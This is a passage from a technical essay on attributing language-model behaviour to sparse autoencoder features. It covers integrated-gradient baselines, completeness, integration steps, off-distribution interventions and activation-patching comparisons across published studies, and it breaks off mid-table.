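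In prompts built from a template, a feature may have different roles at different positions, so Marks and colleagues treat the feature at each position as a separate node and average its effect over examples. In free-form text, positions don't correspond across examples, so they sum each feature's effects over tokens before averaging over examples.

Summing a feature's credits across tokens keeps the sign of each effect, so positive and negative credits can cancel. Suppose one feature has credits of +3 and −3 on two tokens, and another has +1 on both. Their signed sums are 0 and 2, but their absolute sums are 6 and 2. The signed sum measures a feature's net effect on the metric, and only it preserves completeness. The absolute sum measures how much the feature moved the metric in either direction.

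The result also depends on whether we take the absolute value before or after combining the effects. Marks and colleagues average the effects first and then compare the absolute value with a threshold, so they drop a feature that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the rest. Delisle and Tan add up absolute credits over tokens, which would rank the same feature highly.

Apollo Research found that attributions of opposite sign cancelled when combined over a dataset, so they used the root mean square, as Fillingham and colleagues later did. Squaring gives extra weight to rare, large credits. A feature with a credit of 10 on one example in 100 and zero on the others has a mean absolute credit of 0.1 but a root mean square of 1. A feature with a credit of 0.5 on every example scores 0.5 on both measures, so it ranks above the first feature by mean absolute credit but below it by root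 mean square.

The baseline affects how much credit cancels when summed over tokens. The feature in the earlier example is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, with a slope of 1. Over 100 tokens, including one where the feature is active, its signed and absolute sums are both 10 if the baseline is zero. If the baseline is the feature's mean, 0.1, the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 19.8.

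### How many steps to take

The average of $N$ slopes only approximates the integral. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the rate at which the metric changes along the path. Marks and colleagues evaluate the slopes at the end of each step nearer the baseline. With that choice, the credits fall short of the true total by about

$$\frac{g(1) - g(0)}{2N}$$

The shortfall depends on the baseline because $g$ depends on it. In the three-feature example, $g$ rises from 4 to 16 on the path from zero, rises from 10 to 14 on the path from the mean, and stays at 6 on the path from the counterfactual.

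| Baseline | Exact total | Total with 5 steps | Total with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Mean | 12 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Evaluating the slopes at the middle of each step would make every entry exact, because the slopes in this example change linearly. For other smooth metrics, doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter with the midpoint rule, but only to about half with the end-of-step rule. With either rule, a baseline twice as far away in the same direction needs roughly twice as many steps for the same relative accuracy, provided the metric curves about as much on the longer path.

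Credit is harder to compute accurately when the metric bends sharply. Suppose the metric is $\min(f, 1)$ and the feature's value is 12. From a baseline of zero, the correct credit is 1, but the slope is nonzero only on the first twelfth of the path. With five midpoints, none falls in that stretch, so the computed credit is 0. Sixteen midpoints give 0.75, and 128 give 1.03. From a baseline of 11, the metric never changes, so a single step gives the correct credit of zero.

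Researchers use very different numbers of steps. Marks and colleagues used 10. Fillingham and colleagues used 5 for their small Shakespeare model and even fewer for GPT-2 Small, to save computation. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient calls for attribution to a network's inputs. Ten steps may well be enough for Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with exact effects, but we can't infer from this how many steps a larger model needs.

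Delisle and Tan let the number of steps depend on the result. They integrated from a baseline of zero, with the model's loss as the metric, starting with 16 midpoints and doubling up to 128. They accepted a run when it met two conditions:

- The credits summed to within 1% of the actual change in the loss.
- Doubling the number of steps again kept at least 48 of the top 50 features.

Of 92 runs, 13 (about one in seven) failed to meet both conditions, even with far more steps than the other studies used. A study with a fixed number of steps and no such check could have similar failures without anyone noticing.

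The paper reports a flaw in its own check, which ranked features by signed sums over tokens even though the published scores use absolute sums. Numerical errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on two tokens cancel in a signed sum but can both inflate an absolute one. Repeating the check on GPT-2 with the published score left all of the top 50 features in place for the standard SAE and 49 of them for the SAE trained with the dominant direction removed. The mismatch therefore made little difference on GPT-2, though the other models could behave differently.

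### Why a correct total doesn't validate the baseline

The 1% check uses the same baseline for the credits and for the change they should add up to, so a baseline can pass even if it is a state the model never reaches. The zero, mean and counterfactual baselines in the three-feature example all pass, though the most important feature depends on which one is used.

The total is also a weak test of the individual credits. If one feature's credit is too high by 5 and another's is too low by 5, the sum is still right. Delisle and Tan's condition on the top 50 features helps, but like the total, it tests only whether the calculation has converged for the chosen baseline.

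The strictness of a 1% tolerance depends on the baseline. Suppose zeroing every feature raises the loss by 8. The check then allows an error of 0.08, which could be larger than most features' credits. Now suppose a counterfactual baseline gives two features credits of +5 and −4.9, for a total of 0.1. The allowed error is only 0.001, so the run could fail even if both credits were accurate to a tenth of a percent. We could avoid this failure by comparing the error with the sum of the absolute credits, which is 9.9 here.

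### When downstream features switch on or off

Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness for continuous metrics. A model's logits meet this condition, but the activation of a feature in a later layer may not, because TopK and JumpReLU encoders switch features on abruptly.

Suppose a downstream JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5 and its pre-activation equals an upstream feature $f$, whose value is 2. Raising $f$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the downstream activation by 2. The activation's slope with respect to $f$ is 0 on the first quarter of the path and 1 on the rest, so the credit is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The missing 0.5 is the jump at the threshold. Adding steps won't recover it, so a gap that persists with more steps may indicate a jump. Fillingham and colleagues use downstream TopK features as their metric, so their connection scores can leave out such jumps.

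Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens. He took five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering one layer and the next, and zeroed one active upstream feature at a time. In 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair, this changed which downstream features were active. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the downstream activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one downstream feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but these features accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU feature's activation changes continuously at zero.

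The usual one-gradient estimate assumes that the same downstream features stay active. Li instead adds the predicted change to every feature's pre-activation, including inactive features, and applies TopK again. He measures the error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. On one Pythia-70M pair, reapplying TopK reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

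That result is for zeroing one feature. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at a token, which is the same as moving that token to the zero baseline, reapplying TopK no longer helped. The error was 0.670 with reselection and 0.631 without. A single gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly, so the predicted pre-activations were already wrong before TopK was applied. Averaging gradients at five points along the path and then reapplying TopK kept the error to at most 0.124. Integrated gradients can handle the pre-activations because they change continuously, and applying TopK afterwards accounts for the jumps caused by selection.

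### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the more accurate downstream features also predicted the model's output better. He inserted each method's predicted features into the model on a subject–verb agreement task and measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 when he selected again and 0.146 when he kept the original selection. Selecting again had given the more accurate features, but its error on the output was larger than the 0.237 he would have got by predicting no change.

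The cause is the SAE error. Suppose an intervention barely changes the downstream activation but switches one feature from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If their directions are at right angles, the reconstruction moves by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The activation is the reconstruction plus the SAE error, so in the real model the error must change by almost exactly the opposite amount. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so the whole spurious change passed to later layers. Keeping the original selection of active features avoids this because it prevents these switches.

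In the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction due to features switching on or off typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the same cancellation should occur wherever a small change in the activation swaps one sizeable feature for another.

The problem also affects credit that passes through several layers. Li predicted features in a third layer by first predicting the middle layer's features and decoding them. The relative error was 0.884 with the original selection of features and 0.999 when they were selected again. Taking a single derivative through both layers, without decoding in the middle, reduced the error to 0.053. Holding the SAE error fixed is a choice about the baseline at a layer where we set the features ourselves, but it can make the prediction wrong at a later layer, where the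 SAE error would normally respond.

### Should the credits add up to the total?

So far we have treated completeness as something a good calculation should achieve. Not everyone agrees that it is worth having. Apollo Research defend it as one of several properties that an attribution method should satisfy:

- The credits sum to the total.
- A variable that the output doesn't depend on gets no credit.
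- If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Two networks that compute the same function give the same credits.

The only methods with these properties are those that add up slopes along some path from the baseline, and weighted averages of such methods. Apollo Research add the requirement that if we rotate the axes so that one points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit. They argue that only the straight path satisfies this.

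Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* establishes uniqueness from other sets of axioms. But a uniqueness proof is a reason to use the method only if you accept its axioms, and none of these arguments determines which baseline to use.

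A reader who replied to Apollo Research's post rejected completeness. He saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, whether zero or the mean, and thought there was no sensible way to obtain completeness. He thought the same about attribution in general, including in decision making. A defender answered that completeness keeps attributions properly normalized, and that numbers without such a bound hardly seem like attributions.

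The disagreement matters most when features are redundant. Suppose the metric is

$$m = \min(1,\; 3f_1 + f_2)$$

with both features at 1. From a baseline of zero, the metric reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path and then stays there. Integrated gradients gives $f_1$ a credit of 3/4 and $f_2$ a credit of 1/4. Both numbers come entirely from slopes at states where the features are below a quarter of their observed strength. Removing either feature alone changes nothing. The critic can fairly ask why slopes so far from the actual input should determine the credit. But removing both features does lower the metric by 1, and if we insist on dividing up that change, we have to look at the part of the path where it happens.

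The objection is weaker when only one feature moves. The integral of the slope then equals the exact effect of the ablation, so the slopes near the baseline are just part of the calculation. People can still dispute the choice of baseline and how to divide an effect among features that move together.

Whether we need completeness depends on how we use the credits. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is clearly desirable when the score matters as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. We need it to claim, for example, that "the SAE error accounts for 30% of this output", but not to choose 50 features to inspect. Researchers who rank features by absolute sums or root mean squares have already given up completeness. Apollo Research acknowledge that their own dataset scores lack it, but found the scores workable in practice.

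### Ablating each feature directly

We can instead give up completeness and ablate the features one at a time. This requires no gradients or integration steps, and each result is exact for that intervention, but we still have to choose the baseline.

If we set features to their baseline one at a time, the number of forward passes depends heavily on the baseline. Consider a prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features on each. With a baseline of zero, only active features can have an effect, so we need 2,000 passes. With a mean baseline, every feature that is ever active needs its own run at every token, so 30,000 such features would take 600,000 passes. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes with either baseline.

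The gap is also large for connections between layers. A commenter on Apollo Research's post compared the compute needed to score every connection between two layers with $d$ features each. Measuring each connection's effect on the loss by ablation takes $d^2$ forward passes, while integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per feature per step. With 1,000 features per layer and ten steps, that is 1,000,000 runs against 10,000. But if we only want to know how the downstream features change, 1,000 ablations are enough, because each run gives the effect on all of them.

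For small jobs, ablation can be simpler and faster. Li timed 48 interventions at one token (16 features at three strengths each) on an A100 graphics processor. Rerunning the layer exactly took 2.93 milliseconds, while his gradient-based prediction took 10.3 milliseconds. He recommends exact recomputation to anyone who only needs the changed downstream features.

In larger searches, I would use integrated gradients to make a shortlist, then directly ablate the shortlisted features and a random sample of low-scoring ones to look for features the estimate missed. Both methods should use the same baseline. Credits computed by moving all the features together can differ from single-feature effects even when both are exact. A test of the estimate's numerical accuracy should therefore also move one feature at a time along the path, because the resulting credit should match that feature's ablation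 effect.

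## Testing whether the baseline takes the model off-distribution

A baseline can pass all the numerical checks in the previous section and still be a state that the model never reaches on real inputs. Training shapes a model's behavior only on the activations that its training inputs produce. If the metric changes a lot between such a baseline and the observed input, some of that change may come from putting the model in a state it wasn't trained on, rather than from the features' normal effect.

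If the baseline is off-distribution, two models that agree on every real input can get different attributions. Suppose exactly one of two features is active on every real input, so $(f_1, f_2)$ is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The metric is $f_1$ in one model and $1 - f_2$ in the other, so they agree on all real inputs. We attribute the metric on the input (1, 0) using a baseline of (0, 0), which is not a real input. In the model that computes $f_1$, the first feature gets a credit of 1. In the other model, the metric is already 1 at the baseline, so neither feature gets any credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same problem in synthetic data, where altering a model only in regions with little data changed the Shapley values but left the test error at zero.

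Using a real input as the baseline fixes the total credit but not how it is split between the features. From (0, 1), the credits sum to 1 in both models, but all the credit goes to the first feature in one model and to the second feature in the other. A slope measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the other fixed, and no two real inputs here differ in only one feature.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that evaluating a model on impossible inputs can be acceptable if we want to describe the model rather than the correlations in its data. Our two models compute different things, so on this view they should get different credits. But we can't read a language model's formula, so we need to find out when its credits depend on states like (0, 0).

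On the prompts about Mary and John, Li and Janson found that for the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation raised the loss by only 11% as much as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Off-distribution states can't explain all of the extra loss from the other three methods, because resampling inserts real values and still typically raised the loss more than mean ablation did.

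### The causal scrubbing objections

*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a model by replacing the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from random inputs. Its appendix gives three reasons for not using zeros or means instead. These reasons concern whole components, and some are much weaker for sparse features.

One objection to using zero or the mean as a baseline is that they take the model off-distribution in an arbitrary way. The appendix illustrates this informally by plotting a module's two-dimensional activations along with zero and the mean. Neither has to be a plausible activation. For instance, if the activations formed a ring, the mean would be in the empty middle.

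This isn't much of an argument against zeroing one rare SAE feature, because zero is that feature's usual value. It does apply to a baseline with every feature at zero, since real tokens have active features. The model then receives the constant vector $b$, which is ideally close to the mean activation, and in many dimensions the mean is an unusual place. Suppose an activation has 512 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all activations then lie 20 to 25 units from the mean, and practically none lie within 15. (Real coordinates are correlated, which widens the range.)

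Setting a component to zero or its mean can also shift the output for reasons unrelated to the component's role. The appendix describes a hypothetical regression model whose predictions happen to rise when an unimportant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation increases the error on data where the model usually predicts too high, which makes the module look useful, but it improves performance on data where the model usually predicts too low.

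Path-based credit has the same problem. If an off-distribution baseline raises the metric by 2, completeness lowers the total credit by 2, so some features lose credit. Trying a second replacement can expose such effects. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, for example, the two ablations gave conflicting results for a head.

The remaining objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix gives the example of a model trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes components. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 when M2 is zero. If M2's mean is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the fallback, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2, however, makes the model perform much worse.

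This objection barely applies to rare features. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, a random draw of its activation is zero 99% of the time, so resampling it is almost the same as zeroing it. The objection is still serious for features that are active on most inputs, because the information may be in how strongly they activate.

### Baseline, path and combinations

The model can go off-distribution at the baseline, between the baseline and the observed values, or when we combine features that never occur together. Avoiding one of these doesn't prevent the others.

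| Where it happens | Baseline of zero | Baseline from a real input |
|---|---|---|
| At the baseline | No features are active | Nothing unusual, if we copy the SAE error too |
| Along the path | All features are weaker than usual | Two inputs' features are active at once |
| When we replace only some features | Features lack their usual companions | Features come from two different inputs |

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of path by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation from it. Some image methods bend the path to keep it close to real images. The paper proves that for one such approach, exact optimal transport between baselines and inputs, the best paths are straight lines, so the method reduces to integrated gradients with a particular rule for pairing baselines with inputs.

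The midpoint of a straight path can be closer to the SAE's constant vector $b$ than real activations usually are. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that pairs of real activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small had an average cosine similarity of 0.42, measured from $b$. If two activations with that similarity are equally far from $b$, their midpoint is 84% as far away. If the path instead starts with all features and the SAE error at zero, its midpoint is only 50% as far from $b$ as the real activation at its end.

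We could also route the path through real data. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) does this for genetic data, using a path that passes only through the genotypes of actual people. An earlier method moved each variable to a valid value but could still produce a combination that no one in the data had. An equivalent path for SAE features would step from one real activation to another, but the credits would then depend on which inputs we stepped through.

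A combination of feature values can be unrealistic even when each value is realistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the real activations fill a disk of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disk. They prove that mixing coordinates is safe only if every combination of individually possible values is possible. SAE features don't meet this condition. For example, a TopK SAE with 64 active features per token can't produce the 63 that remain after we ablate one.

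Missing one feature in 64 may be harmless, but arbitrary combinations do affect the model differently. Giglemiani and colleagues started from real activations in GPT-2 Small and moved toward various targets in steps of 0.5, recording where the final layer's activations changed fastest. (Earlier movement usually has little effect, so an early change means the model is sensitive to that direction.)

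| Target | Average step with the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Synthetic, with similarly rare features | 49.6 |
| Synthetic, also matching similarities between features | 43.5 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52.5 |

Synthetic activations built from features with realistic strengths and frequencies behaved more like random points than like real activations, partly because they were farther away. Matching the similarities between features closed most of the gap, but even those synthetic activations were less robust to small perturbations than real ones.

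One way to avoid strange combinations of features is to resample features conditional on which others are active and how strongly. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* calls this cluster resampling and found smaller circuits with it than with zero or resample ablation. The smaller circuits may not be an improvement, because values chosen to fit the remaining features can restore information that the ablation was meant to remove.

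### Feature strengths that the encoder never produces

JumpReLU SAEs have an additional problem along the path, because their encoder never produces a value between 0 and a feature's threshold $\theta$. On a path from zero, a feature with observed value $f$ has the value $\alpha f$, which lies in that gap whenever

$$0 < \alpha < \frac{\theta}{f}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a feature at 5 spends 10% of the path in the gap, a feature at 1 spends 50%, and a feature at 0.6 spends 83%. So if one active feature is barely above its threshold, most points on the path include a value the encoder can't produce. If the baseline is another input, any feature active on only one of the two inputs also crosses its gap.

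ReLU SAEs have no such gap. TopK SAEs have no fixed threshold either, but they limit the number of active features. If two inputs each have 64 active features and share none, the point halfway between them has 128.

A value in the gap doesn't prove that the model's activation is unrealistic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the threshold because a pre-activation can be slightly positive even when its feature is absent. On real inputs, later layers may therefore receive weak traces of a feature, which the SAE leaves in its error. They are less likely to receive all of a token's features at a tenth of their usual strength.

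Behavior in the gap can still change the credits. Let

$$m = 4f_1 + f_2 + h(f_1)\,f_2$$

where $h$ rises from 0 to 1 as $f_1$ goes from 0 to 0.25, falls back to 0 at 0.5, and stays there. If $f_1$ has a threshold of 0.5, the last term is zero in every state that the encoder can produce. Without that term, the input (1, 4) would give each feature a credit of 4. On the path from zero, however, $f_1$ passes through the gap while $f_2$ is rising. The last term moves one unit of credit from $f_1$ to $f_2$, so they get 3 and 5.

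The total is still 8, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal this. Switching the features on one at a time and averaging over the orders would give 4 and 4, because that method uses only zero and the observed values. But it creates more combinations that may never occur.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. For reference, they also computed it between sets of natural activations. They tested three interventions:

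- adding the difference between the mean activations of two conditions
- replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction
- exchanging a learned part of the activation between two inputs, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS)

All three gave distances above the reference. The SAE result involved no ablation, so leaving out the SAE error was enough to move the activations off-distribution. This is a reason to add the error back when we compute credits.

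Grant and colleagues stress that divergence doesn't necessarily make a result wrong. It is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a value, changing that value from 3 to 8 has no effect, even if 8 never occurs on natural inputs. Divergence is harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

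They construct a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three ReLU units is positive. One unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This unit outputs zero on all four. Adding the difference between the class means to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the answer becomes "A". The intervention produces the expected answer, but through a unit that outputs zero when the network gives that answer on natural inputs.

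A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch leaves the answer at "A" in some contexts. But with the patch in place, a context signal of 0.8 produces a third answer, "C", which requires a signal of at least 1 on natural inputs.

Their remedy applies to trained interventions, such as DAS. It adds a penalty for the distance between the activation after the intervention and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training.

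The penalty requires natural examples with known properties, and it reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. We also can't apply the penalty directly to a zero or mean baseline, because there is nothing to train.

They also propose a test that we could use on a baseline. It estimates the local shape of the natural distribution from nearby activations, finds the part of the changed activation that falls outside that shape, and adds that part to other natural activations. If the output hardly changes, the test classifies the divergence as harmless.

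Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked how well such tests work by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that gave the expected answer, distance to the nearest natural activation poorly predicted which ones had used a planted pathway, scoring between 0.20 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most combinations of model, task and type of pathway, the interventions that used a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than those that didn't. The test that Grant and colleagues proposed was inconsistent, scoring between 0.23 and 0.87.

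Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

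They also ran this test on the original models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including patches from another real input, depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the model's main directions, for which about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. These results are reassuring about counterfactual baselines on simple tasks, but the experiments didn't test zeroing all SAE features and would have missed most unnatural combinations.

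### When the question calls for an unnatural state

Some researchers reply that answering certain questions requires taking the model off-distribution. If we ask what a model needs to produce a behavior from nothing, we have to remove everything that contributes to it, including what all the inputs share.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations, whereas zeros and random noise can move it far from them. But mean and resample ablation also preserve whatever is constant across the data, so features shared by all the examples receive no attribution, as we saw with task means.

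If a feature is active on every input, no realistic baseline sets it to zero. We can either leave its constant part out of the explanation or accept an unnatural state. If we do set it to zero, I would also test lowering it only to its smallest natural value and compare the effects. Suppose the feature ranges from 8 to 12, and lowering it from 12 to 8 reduces the metric by 4. If lowering it from 12 to 0 reduces the metric by 12, the effect per unit is the same, and the zero baseline seems less likely to be disrupting the model. A drop of 40 would be harder to explain by the feature's normal role.

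Whether an unnatural state is a problem also depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen both point out. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that a model normally uses a feature, but it may not matter if we claim only that changing the feature can control the output.

### Practical checks

We can collect several thousand real activations and measure the distance from the baseline to its nearest neighbor among them. We should compare this distance with the nearest-neighbor distances for real activations outside the collection. We should also test several points along the path.

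This check can make the mean look better than it is. The average squared distance from an activation to the mean is half the average squared distance between two activations. So in the 512-coordinate example, the mean is about 23 units from a typical activation, while two activations are typically about 32 units apart. Measuring each state's norm after subtracting the mean reveals the problem, because the norm is zero at the mean and about 23 for a typical activation.

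*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used both kinds of check on Gemma 3. After its interventions, activations had 0.91 to 1.10 times their original norms, and the middle 90% of natural pairs had norm ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The paper describes the activations' cosine similarity to the originals, which was above 0.99, as well within the natural range. But 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least about 0.997, so a value of 0.992 would be unusual. When nearly all real activations are this similar, subtracting their mean before computing cosine similarity makes the comparison more informative.

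To test whether an effect is specific to a feature, we can compare it with the effect of ablating random active features with similar values. Feature directions have unit length, so setting a feature from 8 to zero moves the model's activation by 8. If that lowers the metric by 3, and ablating other features with values near 8 lowers it by 2.8 on average, most of the effect is probably general damage. If ablating the others lowers it by only 0.2, the effect is more specific to the feature. However, ablating one feature can also disrupt its cancellation with others, as Delisle and Tan found.

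The result of this test depends on the control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that random directions affect the output less than directions that match how real activations vary. Earlier work had found SAE errors surprisingly harmful compared with random changes of the same size. When the controls matched how real activations vary, the difference mostly disappeared, though this varied by layer. The paper also found that directions that subtract the original activation have larger effects than those that don't. An ablation therefore needs a control that also removes something, such as ablating another active feature. For a whole baseline, the control could move the activation the same distance toward another real activation.

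The last check is whether the metric changes smoothly along the path. We already compute it at each step, so we only need to plot it. Suppose a zero baseline gives a total credit of 10, and 8 of those units come from the first tenth of the path. Most of the credit then depends on states in which every feature is at less than a tenth of its observed strength. Adding integration steps would measure the credit from these states more accurately, but it wouldn't make the states more realistic.

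A sudden change isn't always a sign of damage. In the GPT-2 experiments by Giglemiani and colleagues, paths between real activations had a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, on average about halfway to the target. We should therefore compare the path from our baseline with several paths between real inputs, and check whether its changes are much steeper or occur much closer to the start.

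## How far activation patching results depend on the replacement value

Most studies that compare replacement values work with attention heads, MLP blocks or edges (connections that carry one component's output into one later component). Unlike sparse features, these units are rarely zero in normal operation. The studies show how much the choice can matter in real language models, but we can't assume that their numbers carry over to SAE features.

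Researchers may find a circuit with one replacement value and evaluate it with another. A study can vary the value in either step or both, and how to interpret a difference in results depends on where the value changed.

### Noise and swapped words

In the earliest of these comparisons, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the parts of a model that matter to its answer. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored some of its activations to their values on the original prompt, and measured how much of the original answer came back. They corrupted prompts either by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

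In one experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, researchers restored five neighboring MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped words instead. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. An influential earlier claim that this model recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers came from experiments with noise.

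They also searched for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using 500 prompts of the kind in which John hands something to Mary. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of each known type they detected when the metric was the probability of the correct name.

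| Type of head | Known heads | Detected with a swapped name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the answer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which signal a repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the right answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each corruption detected six of the 13 heads, but not the same six.

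Part of the reason may be that noise takes the model off-distribution. On the original prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they kept this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Noise also made one head that normally helps with the task appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapped words wherever a suitable swap exists.

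The corruption also limits what a metric can detect. With the swapped name, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. With noise, the probability was 0.13 and could fall further. This is why the probability metric missed one of the negative name movers after a swap. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the probability to 0.0005, and neither negative head was then detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference.

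The results also depend on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers. Corrupting the first two names in the sentence instead found all three with almost every combination of corruption method and metric.

On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping words produced a stronger peak than noise did. Li and Janson compared noise with a fitted constant on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's embeddings, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, the best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, and windows centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2%, and windows centered on those same layers averaged 7.0%. Noise therefore spread the effect over layers that contributed almost nothing when the constant was used.

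Experimenters must also choose how much noise to add. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* warns that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, a model can still give the right answer. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 while searching for circuits in GPT-2 Small. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most erratic at around 0.2.

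### Testing one circuit in several ways

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) took three published circuits and changed only the test, so any change in a circuit's score came from the test.

For the circuit that completes the sentences about John and Mary, the original evaluation replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three different names, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Resampling from those prompts instead gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant when the test replaced whole heads, but not when it replaced edges. Replacing edges instead of heads changed the median score more, pushing it well above 100%, so the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

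The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. The original evaluation used about seven prompts per sentence template. An average over so few prompts still contains some information about particular names, so it may act partly like a resampled value.

These scores are averages, and scores on individual prompts vary widely. The middle half of the prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but on few individual prompts.

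The second circuit, from a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts argument names in Python documentation. When the test replaced edges, the circuit scored much higher with mean values than with resampled values.

The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, identifies whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to zero when resampled activations replaced the mean. The resampled activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied evidence for a wrong answer. The model was right about a third of the time with everything set to the mean, as if guessing among the three sports, but never with everything resampled. This doesn't refute the study that found the circuit, because its goal was to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit.

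An invented example shows how accuracy can collapse like this. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the logit of the athlete's sport and the rest of the model adds 4. Replacing either part's output with its mean spreads that part's contribution evenly over the three sports, while replacing it with a resampled value adds the contribution to one wrong sport. The table gives the right sport's logit minus the logit of that wrong sport.

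| What we replace | With means | With resampled values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
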